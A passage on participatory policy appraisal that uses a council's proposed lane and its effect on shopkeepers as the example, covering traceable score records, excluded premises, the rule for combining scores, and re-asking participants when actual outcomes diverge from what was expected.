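| The panel's weight for trade: 0.143 | A model of the panel's choices, which a named analyst fitted | 30 April 2026 | Panel members can check what the model implies, and any resident can ask for a new survey |

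The software should link every result to the entries it used. If a shopkeeper successfully challenges the wording of a premise, staff can find the affected scores and ask participants to revise them. The record should also list each premise the council excluded, such as the demand to keep the hostel's guests off the shopping street, with the rule used to exclude it and the official responsible. It should also include the rule for combining people's scores, because using the mean instead of the lowest score can change the verdict.

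The council can use the dates to see when it may need to ask again. The last stage of Edenhofer and Kowarsch's approach is to compare a policy's actual consequences with the expected ones and revise the objectives if necessary. Suppose the council creates the lane and finds a year later that the shops have lost 6 per cent of their trade. Ben gave his weight for a loss of up to 2 per cent, so the council would have to show him the new figure and ask him again before using his weight in the review.
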